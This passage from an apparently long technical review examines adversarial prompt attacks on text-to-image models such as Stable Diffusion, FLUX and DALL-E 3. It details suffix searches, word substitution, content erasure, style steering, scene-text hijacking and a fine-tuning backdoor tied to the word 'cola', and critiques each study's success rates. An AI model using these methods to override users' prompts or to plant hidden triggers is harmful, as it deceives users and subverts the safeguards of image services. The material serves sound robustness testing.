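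The average rates are less precise than 2,000 independent images would give, because the images came from only 20 suffixes and those that share a suffix tend to succeed or fail together. Adding prompts and targets would make the averages more reliable than adding images would.

The search for suffixes could use only whole English words, excluding the 20 whose token vectors were closest to the target's. This filter was weak. For "bird", it removed "phone" and "knowledge" but allowed "finch" and "hummingbird". On Stable Diffusion 2.1, every suffix for birds contained the name of a kind of bird, and every suffix for dogs contained "terrier" or "chihuahua". For example, the suffix "tongue pied chihuahua terrier" turned a knife into a dog.

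A reader of the prompt could guess the target from such a suffix. But the attack does show that the added words can make the model drop the object the prompt asked for. Yang and colleagues write that just adding the target's name doesn't achieve this, but their results table has no row for that test. A tester should run it as a control to see how much the search adds.

Some suffixes were less obvious, such as "rwby migration reed mone", which made Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw birds instead of cars. The model still drew cars when only one of these four words followed the prompt, and it drew birds only when all four did.

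**Reuse on other prompts.** The suffixes for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on clean prompts that the search had never used. Yang and colleagues tested each suffix on the other three categories, with 300 images per suffix. The dog-to-person suffix passed the full test on 99.0% of its images, and the knife-to-car suffix passed on 34.0%. All the prompts had the same short form, so it's unclear how well the suffixes would work with longer descriptions.

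**Transfer to another model.** Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 use different CLIP encoders. Suffixes found on 2.1 succeeded 66.8% of the time on 1.4, and suffixes found on 1.4 succeeded 50.4% of the time on 2.1. The original object disappeared about equally often in both directions (71.3% and 72.3% of images, respectively), but 21.9% of images on 2.1 lost the original without showing the target, compared with 4.5% on 1.4.

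Yang and colleagues also show examples of the attack succeeding on two commercial services, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Imagine Art. DALL-E 3 rewrites each prompt before generating an image, which makes transfer harder. The paper gives no success rates for either service, so the examples show only that transfer can happen. The measured rates come from two older models that rely entirely on CLIP, so they are weak evidence about FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, which also process the prompt with T5.

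### Object attacks on full sentences

Zhang, Wang and Liu tested a harder case on Stable Diffusion 2.1, because their clean prompts were full sentences, such as "A lion roars majestically in the heart of the savannah". Their attack also projects onto real tokens, but it aims only at reference images. It first generates $U=10$ pictures of the target with a prompt such as "a photo of toucan", and then minimises

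$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\left(1-\cos(f_u,f)\right)$$

where $f_u$ is the CLIP embedding of reference picture $u$ and $f$ is the embedding of the adversarial prompt.

Zhang, Wang and Liu changed the prompt in two ways to steer the model toward a target object. When they added a five-token suffix, a classifier assigned 17.9% of the resulting images to the target. When they kept the nouns and replaced the verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs, the rate was 25.7%. They also ran ATM and RIATIG on the same task, and neither exceeded 1.3%, against a base rate of 0.1%.

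Success rose steadily with the number of tokens that the attacker controlled:

| Change to the prompt | Images classified as the target |
|---|---|
| One added token | 1.6% |
| Two added tokens | 5.6% |
| Three added tokens | 11.0% |
| Four added tokens | 14.9% |
| Five added tokens | 17.9% |
| Prepositions replaced | 2.4% |
| Adjectives and adverbs replaced | 4.0% |
| Verbs replaced | 6.8% |
| All of these word types replaced | 25.7% |

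Zhang, Wang and Liu conclude from the last four rows that verbs are especially important to a prompt's meaning. Another explanation is that a verb often takes up two words, as in "is docked", which gives the attacker two tokens to work with.

Word substitution succeeded more often than suffixes, even though its prompts matched the reference images less well (average cosine similarity of 0.282, against 0.318 for suffixes). This again suggests that the search score predicts the generated image imperfectly. Substitution may work better because it removes part of the original scene, while a suffix leaves all of it in the prompt to compete with the target object.

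The text encoder can still help predict which prompts will work. Zhang, Wang and Liu used CLIP to classify the adversarial prompts without generating images. Among prompts that CLIP assigned to the target category, 66.9% produced the target in at least one of ten images, compared with 21.8% of all prompts (both figures are averages over suffixes of one to five tokens). A tester who can generate only a limited number of images could use this check to decide which prompts to try first, but not to measure success, since about a third of the selected prompts failed.

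They also examined the denoiser's attention maps at the first step. For 83.6% of the successful prompts with one added token, a person could recognise the target's outline in the map. This suggests that the text determines the object very early. They don't report the same figure for unsuccessful prompts, so it is unclear whether the outline predicts success.

### Why the two results differ so much

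On Stable Diffusion 2.1, MMP-Attack succeeded on 86.4% of images with four added tokens, while the suffix attack of Zhang, Wang and Liu succeeded on 14.9% with four and 17.9% with five. The tests differed in several ways:

| | MMP-Attack | Zhang, Wang and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | "a photo of car" | A full sentence with an action and a place |
| Targets | Five common categories | Ten, including toucan, vampire and zombie |
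| Combinations of prompt and target | 20 | 1,000 |
| Forbidden words | The 20 nearest by CLIP token vectors | The ten nearest by Word2Vec, a separate model of word meaning |
| What the search aimed for | One reference photo and a phrase | Ten generated reference images |
| Judge | Object detector | CLIP classifier on the whole picture |
| Original must be absent | Yes | No |

The last row makes MMP-Attack's higher rate more surprising, because its test was stricter in that respect. Part of the gap could come from how success was measured, since a detector counts a small bird in the corner of a picture, while a classifier that labels the whole image might assign a different label. Accidental successes don't explain the gap, because the base rates were close to zero in both studies.

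The length of the clean prompt probably matters most. In MMP-Attack's test, the suffix is half of the text and the rest names only one object. In a full sentence, the attacker's four or five tokens have to outweigh an object, an action and a place. In Zhang, Wang and Liu's tests, the success rate rose both when the attacker added more tokens and when they replaced parts of the sentence, which fits this explanation. The word filters could also matter, since MMP-Attack's filter allowed the names of breeds and species. Neither study varied these factors one at a time against the other's setup, so their relative importance is unknown.

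In a third result for the same generation of models, Shahgir and colleagues found a rate of 26.4% for entity swaps. This is a share of suffixes, not images, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two results. But their prompts were short scenes such as "A backpack in a forest", and the rate was much closer to that of Zhang, Wang and Liu. Testers should therefore use clean prompts as long and detailed as those real users write. A success rate measured on "a photo of car" may greatly overstate how easily an attacker can override a detailed description.

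### Newer methods

Since 2025, several researchers have replaced token-by-token gradient search with language models or other text search methods. Most of this work is on prompt inversion, which means finding a prompt that reproduces a given image. *EDITOR* (2025) attributes unreadable prompts to projection onto tokens. It starts from an automatic caption of the target image, refines the caption's representation by gradient descent without projecting at each step, and then uses a separate model to turn the result back into text. In its own tests on four datasets, it beat earlier methods on image similarity and readability.

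*Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) combines a language model with CLIP to write a prompt that fits a given image, without using gradients. *PromptEvolver* (2026) evolves whole prompts in natural language.

These methods produce readable text, but on their own they are not attacks in the sense used here. A prompt inversion method may write "a bird on a beach" because it has no clean prompt about a car to override and no forbidden words to avoid. These methods are still useful to a tester who needs a reference image as the target. If a freely written prompt can't reproduce the image on a given model, an adversarial suffix probably can't either, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the model is robust.

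*CAHS-Attack* (2025) uses suffix search for a different purpose. It builds suffixes from individual characters with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. It attributes Stable Diffusion's weakness mainly to the CLIP text encoder.

*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses an untargeted version of the search to check whether a service runs the model it claims to. It adds a suffix to the prompt and moves the prompt's embedding away from that of the clean prompt until the concepts in the image change. The step at which they change depends on the model, so prompts near that point can help identify it.

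Attackers can also build the object swap into the model. In one experiment in *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025), fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on chosen images made prompts containing "cola" produce one particular brand. The attacker needs control over the weights, but the user's prompt stays unchanged, so it has no odd suffix to notice.

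## Steering toward a semantic goal

An attacker who wants an image of a bird can search for a prompt whose embedding is close to that of a bird. A semantic goal, such as a watercolour style or the absence of a car, has no single target embedding because very different images can satisfy it. A watercolour can show a car, a harbour or a cat, and almost any picture meets the goal of not containing a car. The attacker can still search using only the text encoder, but needs another way to score prompts against the goal. Categories of prohibited content are also semantic goals, and testers usually take them one harm at a time.

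### Moving away from the clean prompt

The simplest score measures how far the prompt has moved. The five-character attack by Zhuang and colleagues turns the clean prompt $x$ into the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\cos\left(\tau(x),\tau(x')\right)$$

where $\tau$ is CLIP's text encoder. The formula contains the clean prompt but no goal, so the search has no preference between a robot, a kitchen and an empty beach. On its own this gives an untargeted attack, but their method for erasing chosen content builds on it.

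They tried three search methods. Greedy search tests candidate characters and keeps those that lower the cosine most. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the encoder's gradients to choose tokens. A genetic algorithm keeps a set of candidate suffixes, changes some of their characters at random, retains the best and repeats. It ran for 50 rounds with 20 candidates each, or about 1,000 suffixes per prompt, which would take roughly half a second at the encoder speed given earlier.

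### Steerable key dimensions

To erase a car and leave the beach alone, the search has to know which parts of the embedding respond to "car". The embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a list of 768 numbers, or dimensions, and no single one stands for cars. Zhuang and colleagues look for dimensions that the chosen content moves in the same direction whatever else the sentence describes. They call these steerable key dimensions. Their own example erased a young man, but the steps for a car would be the same:

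1. ChatGPT writes $n$ short scenes that end with the content to erase, such as "The sun set over the horizon and a car".
2. Deleting "and a car" from each scene gives a shorter partner, "The sun set over the horizon".
3. The encoder turns both sentences of pair $i$ into embeddings. Subtracting the shorter sentence's embedding from the longer one's gives a difference vector $d_i$.
4. The signs of the differences vote on each dimension $j$, which counts as a key dimension if

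$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sign}(d_{i,j})\right|>\epsilon n$$

Here is a made-up example with four pairs, four dimensions and $\epsilon=0.9$. The sum of the signs must be above 3.6 or below −3.6, so all four pairs must agree in sign.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | +0.30 | −0.12 | +0.45 | −0.02 |
| Pair 2 | +0.22 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
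| Pair 3 | +0.41 | −0.15 | +0.38 | +0.01 |
| Pair 4 | +0.18 | −0.11 | +0.52 | −0.03 |
| Sum of signs | +4 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Key dimension? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Dimension 3 has the largest average change (0.31) but fails the vote because one sentence moved it the other way. Dimension 2 passes with an average change of only −0.12, because the vote depends only on whether the changes agree in direction.

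The result is a mask $I$, which is $(1,1,0,0)$ in this example. The erasing attack then solves

$$\min_{x'}\cos\left(\tau(x)\odot I,\;\tau(x')\odot I\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number, so the zeros remove every dimension that lost the vote. Suppose the clean prompt's embedding is $(0.6,-0.3,0.5,0.4)$ and the search compares three suffixes:

| Suffix | Embedding with the suffix | Cosine over all dimensions | Cosine over key dimensions |
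|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.3, −0.5, 0.4) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| C | (0.1, 0.2, −0.5, −0.4) | −0.65 | 0.00 |

A lower cosine is better for the attacker. The untargeted search scores A better than B, although A changes neither of the dimensions that respond to "car". The erasing search scores B better than A, but it gives C the same score as B, even though C also reverses everything else in the embedding. Zhuang and colleagues describe their method as constraining the perturbation to the key dimensions, but the formula only ignores the other dimensions, so it does nothing to preserve the beach.

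The experiments used ten pairs with $\epsilon=0.9$. If nine signs agreed and one didn't, they would sum to 8, which is below the threshold of 9, so all ten had to agree. If the signs were random, a dimension would pass with probability 1/512, so one or two of the 768 would pass by chance. A bigger problem is that the sentences in each pair also differ in length and in the words "and a", so a dimension that reacts to any added phrase could pass as a key dimension for cars.

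### What the scores show

Zhuang and colleagues tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had ChatGPT write 20 prompts describing simple scenes, added five characters to each, and generated ten images per prompt. They measured the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between each image and a text. They compared images from the untargeted attack with the whole clean prompt, and images from the erasing attack with "This is a photo of" followed by the content to erase.

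| Five added characters | Score against the clean prompt (untargeted) | Score against the erased content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| PGD | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

The average fall in the untargeted test, from 0.277 to 0.203, is larger than it looks because even a badly matched image and text rarely score near zero. It is about the same size as the fall in the paper's bicycle-to-robot case study, described earlier, where the score went from 0.293 to 0.217. The standard deviation of the scores also nearly doubled, from 0.022 to 0.042, which suggests that some images changed completely while others barely changed.

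The erasing result is harder to interpret. The score fell by 0.043, less than the 0.074 in the untargeted test, but the two columns use different texts, so the falls aren't comparable. The natural control would be to delete the content from the clean prompt, generate images from the rest, and score them against the deleted phrase. If pictures of a plain brick wall score 0.18 for "bicycle", then 0.186 means that the attack erased nearly every bicycle, whereas a control score of 0.12 would mean that many survived. The table doesn't include this control, and a tester who repeats the experiment should add it.

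*CAHS-Attack*, which uses a tree search over characters, includes a rerun of Zhuang's attacks on the same model with many more images, 50 for each of 1,000 categories from the ImageNet picture collection. The short prompts followed the pattern "A photo of [category]", and ChatGPT wrote longer, more detailed ones. The paper also includes separate tests of the two halves of its own attack.

| Attack | CLIP score, short prompts | CLIP score, long prompts |
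|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Zhuang's genetic algorithm | 0.257 | 0.318 |
| CAHS, three characters added at the end | 0.259 | 0.323 |
| CAHS, three characters changed inside the prompt | 0.163 | 0.256 |
| CAHS, both | 0.149 | 0.253 |

In a rerun, Zhuang's attack lowered the score by 0.022 on short prompts, less than a third of the fall in the original study, and did not lower it on long ones. The rerun comes from a paper proposing a competing method, so its researchers had little reason to tune the older attack carefully, but their own three-character suffix did no better. The long-prompt result also fits the pattern for specific targets, where a few added tokens were less effective against a detailed sentence.

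Almost all of the larger effect came from changing characters inside the prompt. In "A photo of [category]", most of the letters that matter belong to the object's name, so the search probably worked by misspelling it. One of the paper's examples breaks the word "bicycle" with a bracket. Whether that counts as an attack is debatable, since the prompt no longer clearly names the object. Changing a single character can also turn "car" into "cat", and a model that then draws a cat has followed the prompt. For this reason, *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) rejects edits that create new English words when testing image generators. This rule would exclude "cat" but not the broken "bicycle". A test report should therefore state whether the attacker may edit the object's name, and give separate rates if so.

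The search assumes that moving a prompt's embedding further will change the image more. Li, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *T2VAttack* on ModelScope, a text-to-video model built on Stable Diffusion. All three of Zhuang's searches moved the embedding a good distance, but the match between video and prompt fell by only 2.3 to 3.3 points from about 81. Across prompts, the rank correlation between how far the embedding moved and how much the match fell was between 0.01 and 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

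One inserted word, found by generating videos and scoring them, moved the embedding about as far and cut the match by 25.1 points. The search optimised the same score used to judge it, so the comparison favours it. The lack of correlation doesn't depend on that comparison, though. Moving an embedding a long way apparently isn't enough, because most directions may have little to do with what the model draws. Videos may behave differently from still images, so the result weakens the assumption for image generators but doesn't refute it.

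*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested FLUX-1.1-Pro, a newer image model, with natural-language perturbations rather than suffixes found by search. The average CLIP score, on a scale of 0 to 100, went from 32.05 to 32.00. The paper's robustness score was 94.73%, where 100% means no change. The two averages alone would give 99.8%, so the scores of individual prompts probably moved by about 5% in both directions and cancelled out, though some of that movement may be ordinary variation between seeds. Averages can hide such changes, so a tester should also compare scores prompt by prompt. The result is little evidence of how FLUX would respond to an optimised suffix.

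### Changing the style and keeping the object

An attacker can steer the search toward a style, provided they can separate the style from the subjects depicted in it. For each style, Zhang, Wang and Liu generated ten reference images from a template that adds a phrase such as "with the watercolor style" to descriptions of various subjects, so that the images have the style in common. The search then uses the same loss, $\mathcal{L}$, as their object attack.

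Every reference image also shows some object, and usually not the one in the clean prompt. Matching the references therefore pulls the prompt toward their subjects and away from its own. To counter this, Zhang, Wang and Liu added a term that protects the original object. They replaced the object in the clean prompt with other objects, so that "A car stands on the beach" might become "A ladybird stands on the beach", and encoded each variant. If $g$ is the clean prompt's embedding and $g_l$ is that of variant $l$, the mask $m$ marks dimension $j$ when

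$$\sum_{l}\text{sign}(g_j-g_{l,j})>9$$

With ten variants, this means that the clean prompt must have the higher value every time. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}=\mathcal{L}+\frac{1}{d}\left\|m\odot(g-f)\right\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the adversarial prompt's embedding and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The added term grows as the marked dimensions drift from their original values.

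The vote resembles that of Zhuang and colleagues, but it is used to keep an object instead of erasing it. Replacing the object also gives a cleaner comparison than deleting it, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. However, this vote does not take an absolute value, so it only marks dimensions that the object raises. In the worked example, it would protect dimension 1 but not dimension 2, although "car" moves both consistently.

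They tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with and without the protection:

| Change to the prompt | Object protected? | At least one of ten images in the style | Single images in the style | Images that still showed the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.5% | 3.7% | 93.2% |
| Five added tokens | Yes | 28.3% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| Five added tokens | No | 66.5% | 39.3% | 71.4% |
| Words replaced, nouns kept | Yes | 29.8% | 10.6% | 85.7% |
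| Words replaced, nouns kept | No | 54.5% | 30.1% | 68.4% |

Zhang, Wang and Liu conclude that an attacker has to balance producing the target style against keeping the object. But they judged style and object separately, and the attack meets its goal only if both are right in the same picture. They don't report how often that happened, though their figures limit the possible range.

With the protection, only 10.5% of the images from the suffix attack were in the right style, so at most 10.5% can have passed both tests. Without it, 39.3% were in the right style and 28.6% had lost the object. Even if every image that lost the object was in the right style, 10.7% of the images passed both tests. So the protection didn't increase the share of images that met the whole goal, and may have reduced it a lot. If style and object were independent, 9% of images would pass both tests with the protection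 and 28% without it. For replaced words, the limits overlap, so they are not enough to tell whether the protection had the same effect. A tester can avoid this problem by judging both conditions on each image and reporting the share that meets both.

The same figures show that a broad goal isn't always easier to reach. With five added tokens, 10.5% of single images reached the target style and 17.9% reached the target object, even though the style had the higher base rate. The style attack included a protection term to preserve the original subject, while the object attack did not. Without that term, the style rate was more than twice the object rate. Preserving the subject can narrow a broad goal, because watercolours of one particular car on a beach are much rarer than watercolours in general.

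The style prompts also matched their reference images less closely than the object prompts did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.219 compared with 0.318. The protection probably explains part of this gap, but it may also be harder to match a single prompt to ten pictures of different things.

Although the search used the same word filter as the object attack, some of the words it added nearly named the style, such as "drawing" for a sketch and "impressionism" for an oil painting. The tables don't include a baseline that simply adds "watercolour" to the prompt, which would show how much the search contributes. When the attack could replace only adjectives and adverbs, it found no successful prompt for sketches or watercolours.

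### Words on a sign that change the scene

Newer generators spell well enough that users can ask for exact words in a picture, usually by putting them in quotation marks. The text encoder receives the quoted words in the same prompt as the scene description, so their meaning can affect more than the lettering. Li, Wang and colleagues reported in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (October 2026) that this happens often. If a prompt asks for a futuristic city with a neon sign reading "a dog in the scene", many current models draw a dog in the street as well as the sign.

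This attack needs only ordinary access to the generator, without gradients or strange tokens. The clean prompt would describe the same city with a neutral sign. To measure the effect, Li, Wang and colleagues wrote 60 harmless goals, half local, such as adding a dog or three umbrellas, and half global, such as adding fog or a watercolour style. They wrote sign text for each goal as a description, a statement about the image and an instruction. They placed each version in a scene where the goal was plausible and one where it was less so, which gave six prompts per goal and 360 images per model.

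A judge that could read the sign might report a dog when the picture contained only lettering. They therefore used text-recognition software to find the lettering and blurred or covered it. A vision-language model then answered two questions about whether the goal appeared in the rest of the picture. An image passed if the average score was above 0.5. As a control, they put neutral text or a made-up word on signs in the same scenes, and none of those images passed.

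| Model | Requested words that appeared correctly | Average judge score | Goals that passed in at least one of six images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-2-dev | 55.6% | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 57.3% | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 73.7% | 0.379 | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 74.0% | 0.382 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 92.1% | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano-Banana-2 (Google) | 94.3% | 0.669 | 98.3% |

The last column counts a goal as met if any of its six images passed. This shows whether an attacker can succeed but overstates how well a typical prompt works. The average scores better reflect a typical prompt, and four of the six models still averaged above the pass mark.

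Misspelling doesn't explain the leakage in the two commercial systems, where 92% of the images with strong leakage also had the key word spelled correctly on the sign. In the open models, the key word was misspelled or missing in most such images, so the models may have drawn some of the dogs in place of the word.

Adding an object, changing the lighting and changing the setting worked most reliably. Exact counts were harder, with 77.8% of those goals passing across the six models. This is partly because the open models often draw the wrong number of things even when the main prompt directly asks for a count. They got direct requests for a count right in only 80.6% of attempts, compared with 96.9% of direct requests across all goals. All six style goals passed on FLUX-2-dev and both commercial systems, but only three passed on Z-Image-Turbo.

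Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling all 1,440 images from the four open models. They agreed with 97.4% of the leaks it flagged, and it caught 82.1% of the leaks they found, so it missed leaks more often than it flagged false ones. The check didn't cover the commercial systems, which had the highest leak rates.

The scores measure how often the sign's meaning appeared in the scene, but not whether the rest of the scene stayed intact. Some of the leakage may also be reasonable, since the test scenes included advertisements and posters, and a designer who asks for a poster with the words "a dog" may well want a picture of one. A tester should decide in advance whether a dog on the poster counts as leakage, or only a dog in the street around it.

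Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a fix on FLUX-2-dev. They found that the scene takes shape before the letters become legible. A CLIP-based measure of leakage peaked at step 20 of denoising, while the spelling kept improving until about step 30. For the first 20 steps, they masked the parts of the quoted words' embeddings that mattered most, then restored them so that the model could finish the lettering.

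On 120 prompts whose quoted words described prohibited content, this reduced the leakage rate from 97.5% to 65.0%. The paper doesn't report the effect on the 60 harmless goals, so the reduction may not apply to a harmless goal such as a dog on a sign. The method needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial services don't have. It also makes the lettering less accurate. The share of requested words that appeared correctly fell from 98.5% to 95.0% on ordinary prompts with one piece of text, and from 93.7% to 86.7% on scenes with several.

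## Search guided by generated images

A good embedding score doesn't guarantee the right picture, so an attacker can instead generate an image from each candidate prompt and score the image. This takes far more computation. The genetic search by Zhuang and colleagues needs about half a second of encoder time per prompt, but it would have to generate 1,000 images if it scored images instead.

An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients through the generator, so one picture gives information about every possible word change. With black-box access, the attacker gets only a score from each picture and usually needs many more pictures.

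### ATM: learning which words to change

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), an untargeted white-box attack on Stable Diffusion. ATM replaces or adds words in the prompt but keeps the noun that names the main object. A CLIP classifier then sorts the generated image into one of 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the attack succeeds if the classifier doesn't choose the original object.

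If $h_i$ is the classifier's score for category $i$ and $y$ is the original object, the search minimises

$$\ell=\max\left(0,\;h_y-\max_{i\neq y}h_i+\kappa\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is a margin, set to 30. For a prompt about a car, the loss falls whenever another category gains on "car", and it reaches zero when one leads by the margin. It makes no difference which category that is.

To get a gradient over words, ATM learns a table $\omega$ with a row for each position in the prompt and a column for each token in the vocabulary. It turns row $k$ into weights with a function called the Gumbel softmax:

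$$w_{k,i}=\frac{e^{(\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/\tau}}$$

The $g_{k,i}$ are random numbers that make the search try different words, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The encoder receives the weighted average of all token vectors, and this average changes smoothly with the table values. For example, if the vocabulary has three words with table values 2, 1 and 0, then without the random numbers the weights at $\tau=1$ are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the average is a blend that matches no word. At $\tau=0.1$ the first word has more than 99.9% of the weight, so the average is almost exactly that word's vector.

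The attack has two stages:

1. For 100 steps, ATM samples a prompt from the table, generates an image, classifies it, and passes the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the table.
2. It then samples 100 prompts from the finished table, generates an image from each, and keeps every prompt whose image the classifier gets wrong.

This requires generating about 200 images per clean prompt and computing a gradient for half of them. Two penalties keep the text close to the original. One uses a language model to favour fluent sentences, and the other favours words with similar meanings.

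Du and colleagues attacked one short and one long prompt for each of the 1,000 categories:

| Clean prompt | Random changes | ATM |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of [category]" | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Longer description written by ChatGPT | 41.4% | 81.2% |

Random changes account for most of the success on short prompts, where ATM adds only 12 percentage points over random changes, compared with 40 on long prompts. The results table doesn't include a success rate for unchanged prompts, so each figure may include some prompts the model would have failed on anyway.

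The second stage also accepts a prompt based on one image. If harmless changes made the model omit the object in 5% of images, the chance of at least one apparent success among 100 such prompts would be $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Any search that selects prompts by the images they generate has this problem, so a tester should generate new images from the selected prompt with new seeds and report only those.

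ATM's success rate depends heavily on its settings. On long prompts, removing both penalties raised the rate from 81.2% to 91.3% but lowered the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial prompts from 0.84 to 0.37. The rate rose from 68.7% with 50 search steps to 81.2% with 100, then fell to 67.2% with 150, a drop that Du and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

The attack can succeed without the model drawing a different object. Du and colleagues write in the supplement to the published version that producing low-quality images is also an objective, because a distorted car lowers the classifier's score for "car". Some altered prompts also name new things. For example, when "steep slopes and a peak" in a description of a mountain became "steep slopes and a peafowl", the model drew a peafowl without a mountain. Omitting the mountain is a failure, but drawing the peafowl follows the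 altered prompt.

*CAHS-Attack* reran ATM and got a much weaker result. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average CLIP score fell from 0.279 to 0.269 on short prompts and rose from 0.318 to 0.331 on long ones. If ATM had removed the main object from most pictures, the score should have fallen on both. The rerun may have found less effective attack prompts, since it served as a baseline for a competing method, or the original 81.2% may include many attacks that affected only a few images.

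### SAGE: readable prompts that lose the object

ATM's altered prompts are often odd to read, such as one that describes a clog as "a type of camouflage with a long, rigid beak". *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAGE, a white-box search for ordinary sentences. Like ATM, SAGE is untargeted, and it tries to lower the score that a group of image classifiers gives to the main object.

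For a clean prompt such as "A photo of a cat", SAGE extends the text one word at a time:

1. A language model, LLaMA, proposes words that could come next.
2. SAGE treats the next two words as free vectors and moves them along the gradient that lowers the classifiers' score for "cat". A penalty is meant to keep the first vector close to one of the proposed words.
3. It adds the proposed word nearest to the first vector.
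4. It repeats the process until the sentence is complete or has ten new words.

The second vector lets SAGE look ahead, because a word that does no harm itself can make the next one more damaging.

The classifiers need to be hard to fool, or the search finds pictures that confuse them instead of pictures without a cat. In a test with 40 searches, human checkers confirmed that 32.5% of the failures were real. The figure rose to 77.5% after the researchers added a classifier trained on object outlines.

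They ran 512 searches per experiment over 20 common objects, with three people judging the pictures:

| Model | Searches that found a failing prompt | Images from those prompts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59.8% | 67.5% |
| DeepFloyd | 52.1% | 60.4% |
| GLIDE | 70.7% | 76.4% |

When greedy search chose LLaMA's words instead, only 6.4% of searches succeeded on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5% on DeepFloyd. DeepFloyd uses T5-XXL as its text encoder, so these failures aren't limited to models that rely on CLIP. But DeepFloyd dates from 2023, and the result isn't direct evidence about FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

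A search counted as successful if more than 10 of 100 images failed, a threshold that is easy to exceed with some models. For five objects that GLIDE draws unreliably, 50.5% of its images were wrong with the simplest prompt, so that prompt alone would have counted as a success. The corresponding figure for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 2.7%.

Many of the prompts also describe scenes that are harder to generate than the clean prompt's. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually handles "A photo of a cat and fish", but when "fighting" replaces "and", 97% of the images have no cat. Such prompts help a tester find where a model fails with ordinary users, but they are weaker evidence of an attack because they describe a different scene.

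SAGE can also add one free vector to a prompt without turning it into a word. In one example, adding the vector to "A photo of a cat" made Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw a car. The altered prompt had a CLIP similarity of 0.742 to the original prompt and only 0.546 to "A photo of a car", so an embedding search aimed at the car phrase would have scored it poorly even though it produced the image the attacker wanted. Adding the word "car" instead often produced both a car and a cat.

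An ordinary user can't type such a vector, so this is not a practical attack on a service. But it shows that the embedding score can miss inputs that work, as well as favour inputs that don't. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues also found vectors that had the same effect on prompts about different objects.

SAGE can also keep the prompt fixed and search for initial noise that produces a bad image. The gradient weakens as it passes back through every denoising step, so during the search SAGE adds a copy of the change to the noise, with a weight of 0.1, at an intermediate step. This gives the gradient a shorter path. SAGE removes the shortcut before generating the final image. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed 80.7% of the failures found this way, compared with 12.5% for standard gradient descent.

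### Searching with outputs alone

Black-box methods don't need the encoder or any gradients. In *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models* (2023), Maus, Chao, Wong and Gardner search for a prompt that makes the model draw a chosen object, either alone or when placed before a clean prompt. An optimiser proposes points in the space of token vectors, the method replaces them with the nearest real tokens, and a classifier scores the resulting images. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that each attack takes about 10,000 queries, which was one of their reasons for developing a search that needs no images.

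RIATIG uses a genetic algorithm to search for prompts whose generated images resemble a target image. It queries the model to score each candidate prompt and combines parts of the best ones. It was designed to produce natural-sounding prompts, but Zhang, Wang and Liu, who ran it for comparison with their own attack, report that its prompts often contained made-up words.

Their comparison covered both RIATIG and ATM, on Stable Diffusion 2.1. An attempt succeeded if at least one of ten images fell in the target category:

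| Method | Five added tokens | Words replaced, nouns kept |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ATM | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| RIATIG | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Zhang, Wang and Liu | 35.1% | 44.8% |

These low rates are consistent with the successes first reported for RIATIG, because the tasks were different. The original test only checked whether a picture matched the target's caption better than it matched 99 random captions, and the attacker could write the whole prompt. In the rerun, the prompt had to keep most of an unrelated sentence, avoid words related to the target, and produce a picture that a classifier assigned to the target.

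Zhang, Wang and Liu's rerun of ATM may not have tested image-guided search. They write that they compared the methods "using the same constraint with different perturbation methods", which seems to mean that ATM's search tried to match the embeddings of reference images, as their own attack does, instead of scoring generated images. They then measured how closely the finished prompts matched those references. With five added tokens, ATM reached an average cosine similarity of 0.202, compared with 0.318 for their own method. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning a distribution over 49,407 tokens.

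So the 4.8% is mainly evidence that ATM's word selection works badly with an embedding score and a specific target, neither of which it was designed for. It is less clear whether RIATIG's search also used the embedding score. The differences were much smaller on the style task, where all the methods had to protect the original object. ATM and RIATIG succeeded on 23.5% to 26.2% of attempts, compared with 17.5% for clean prompts and 28.3% to 29.8% for the attack of Zhang, Wang and Liu.

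### Tree search and other recent methods

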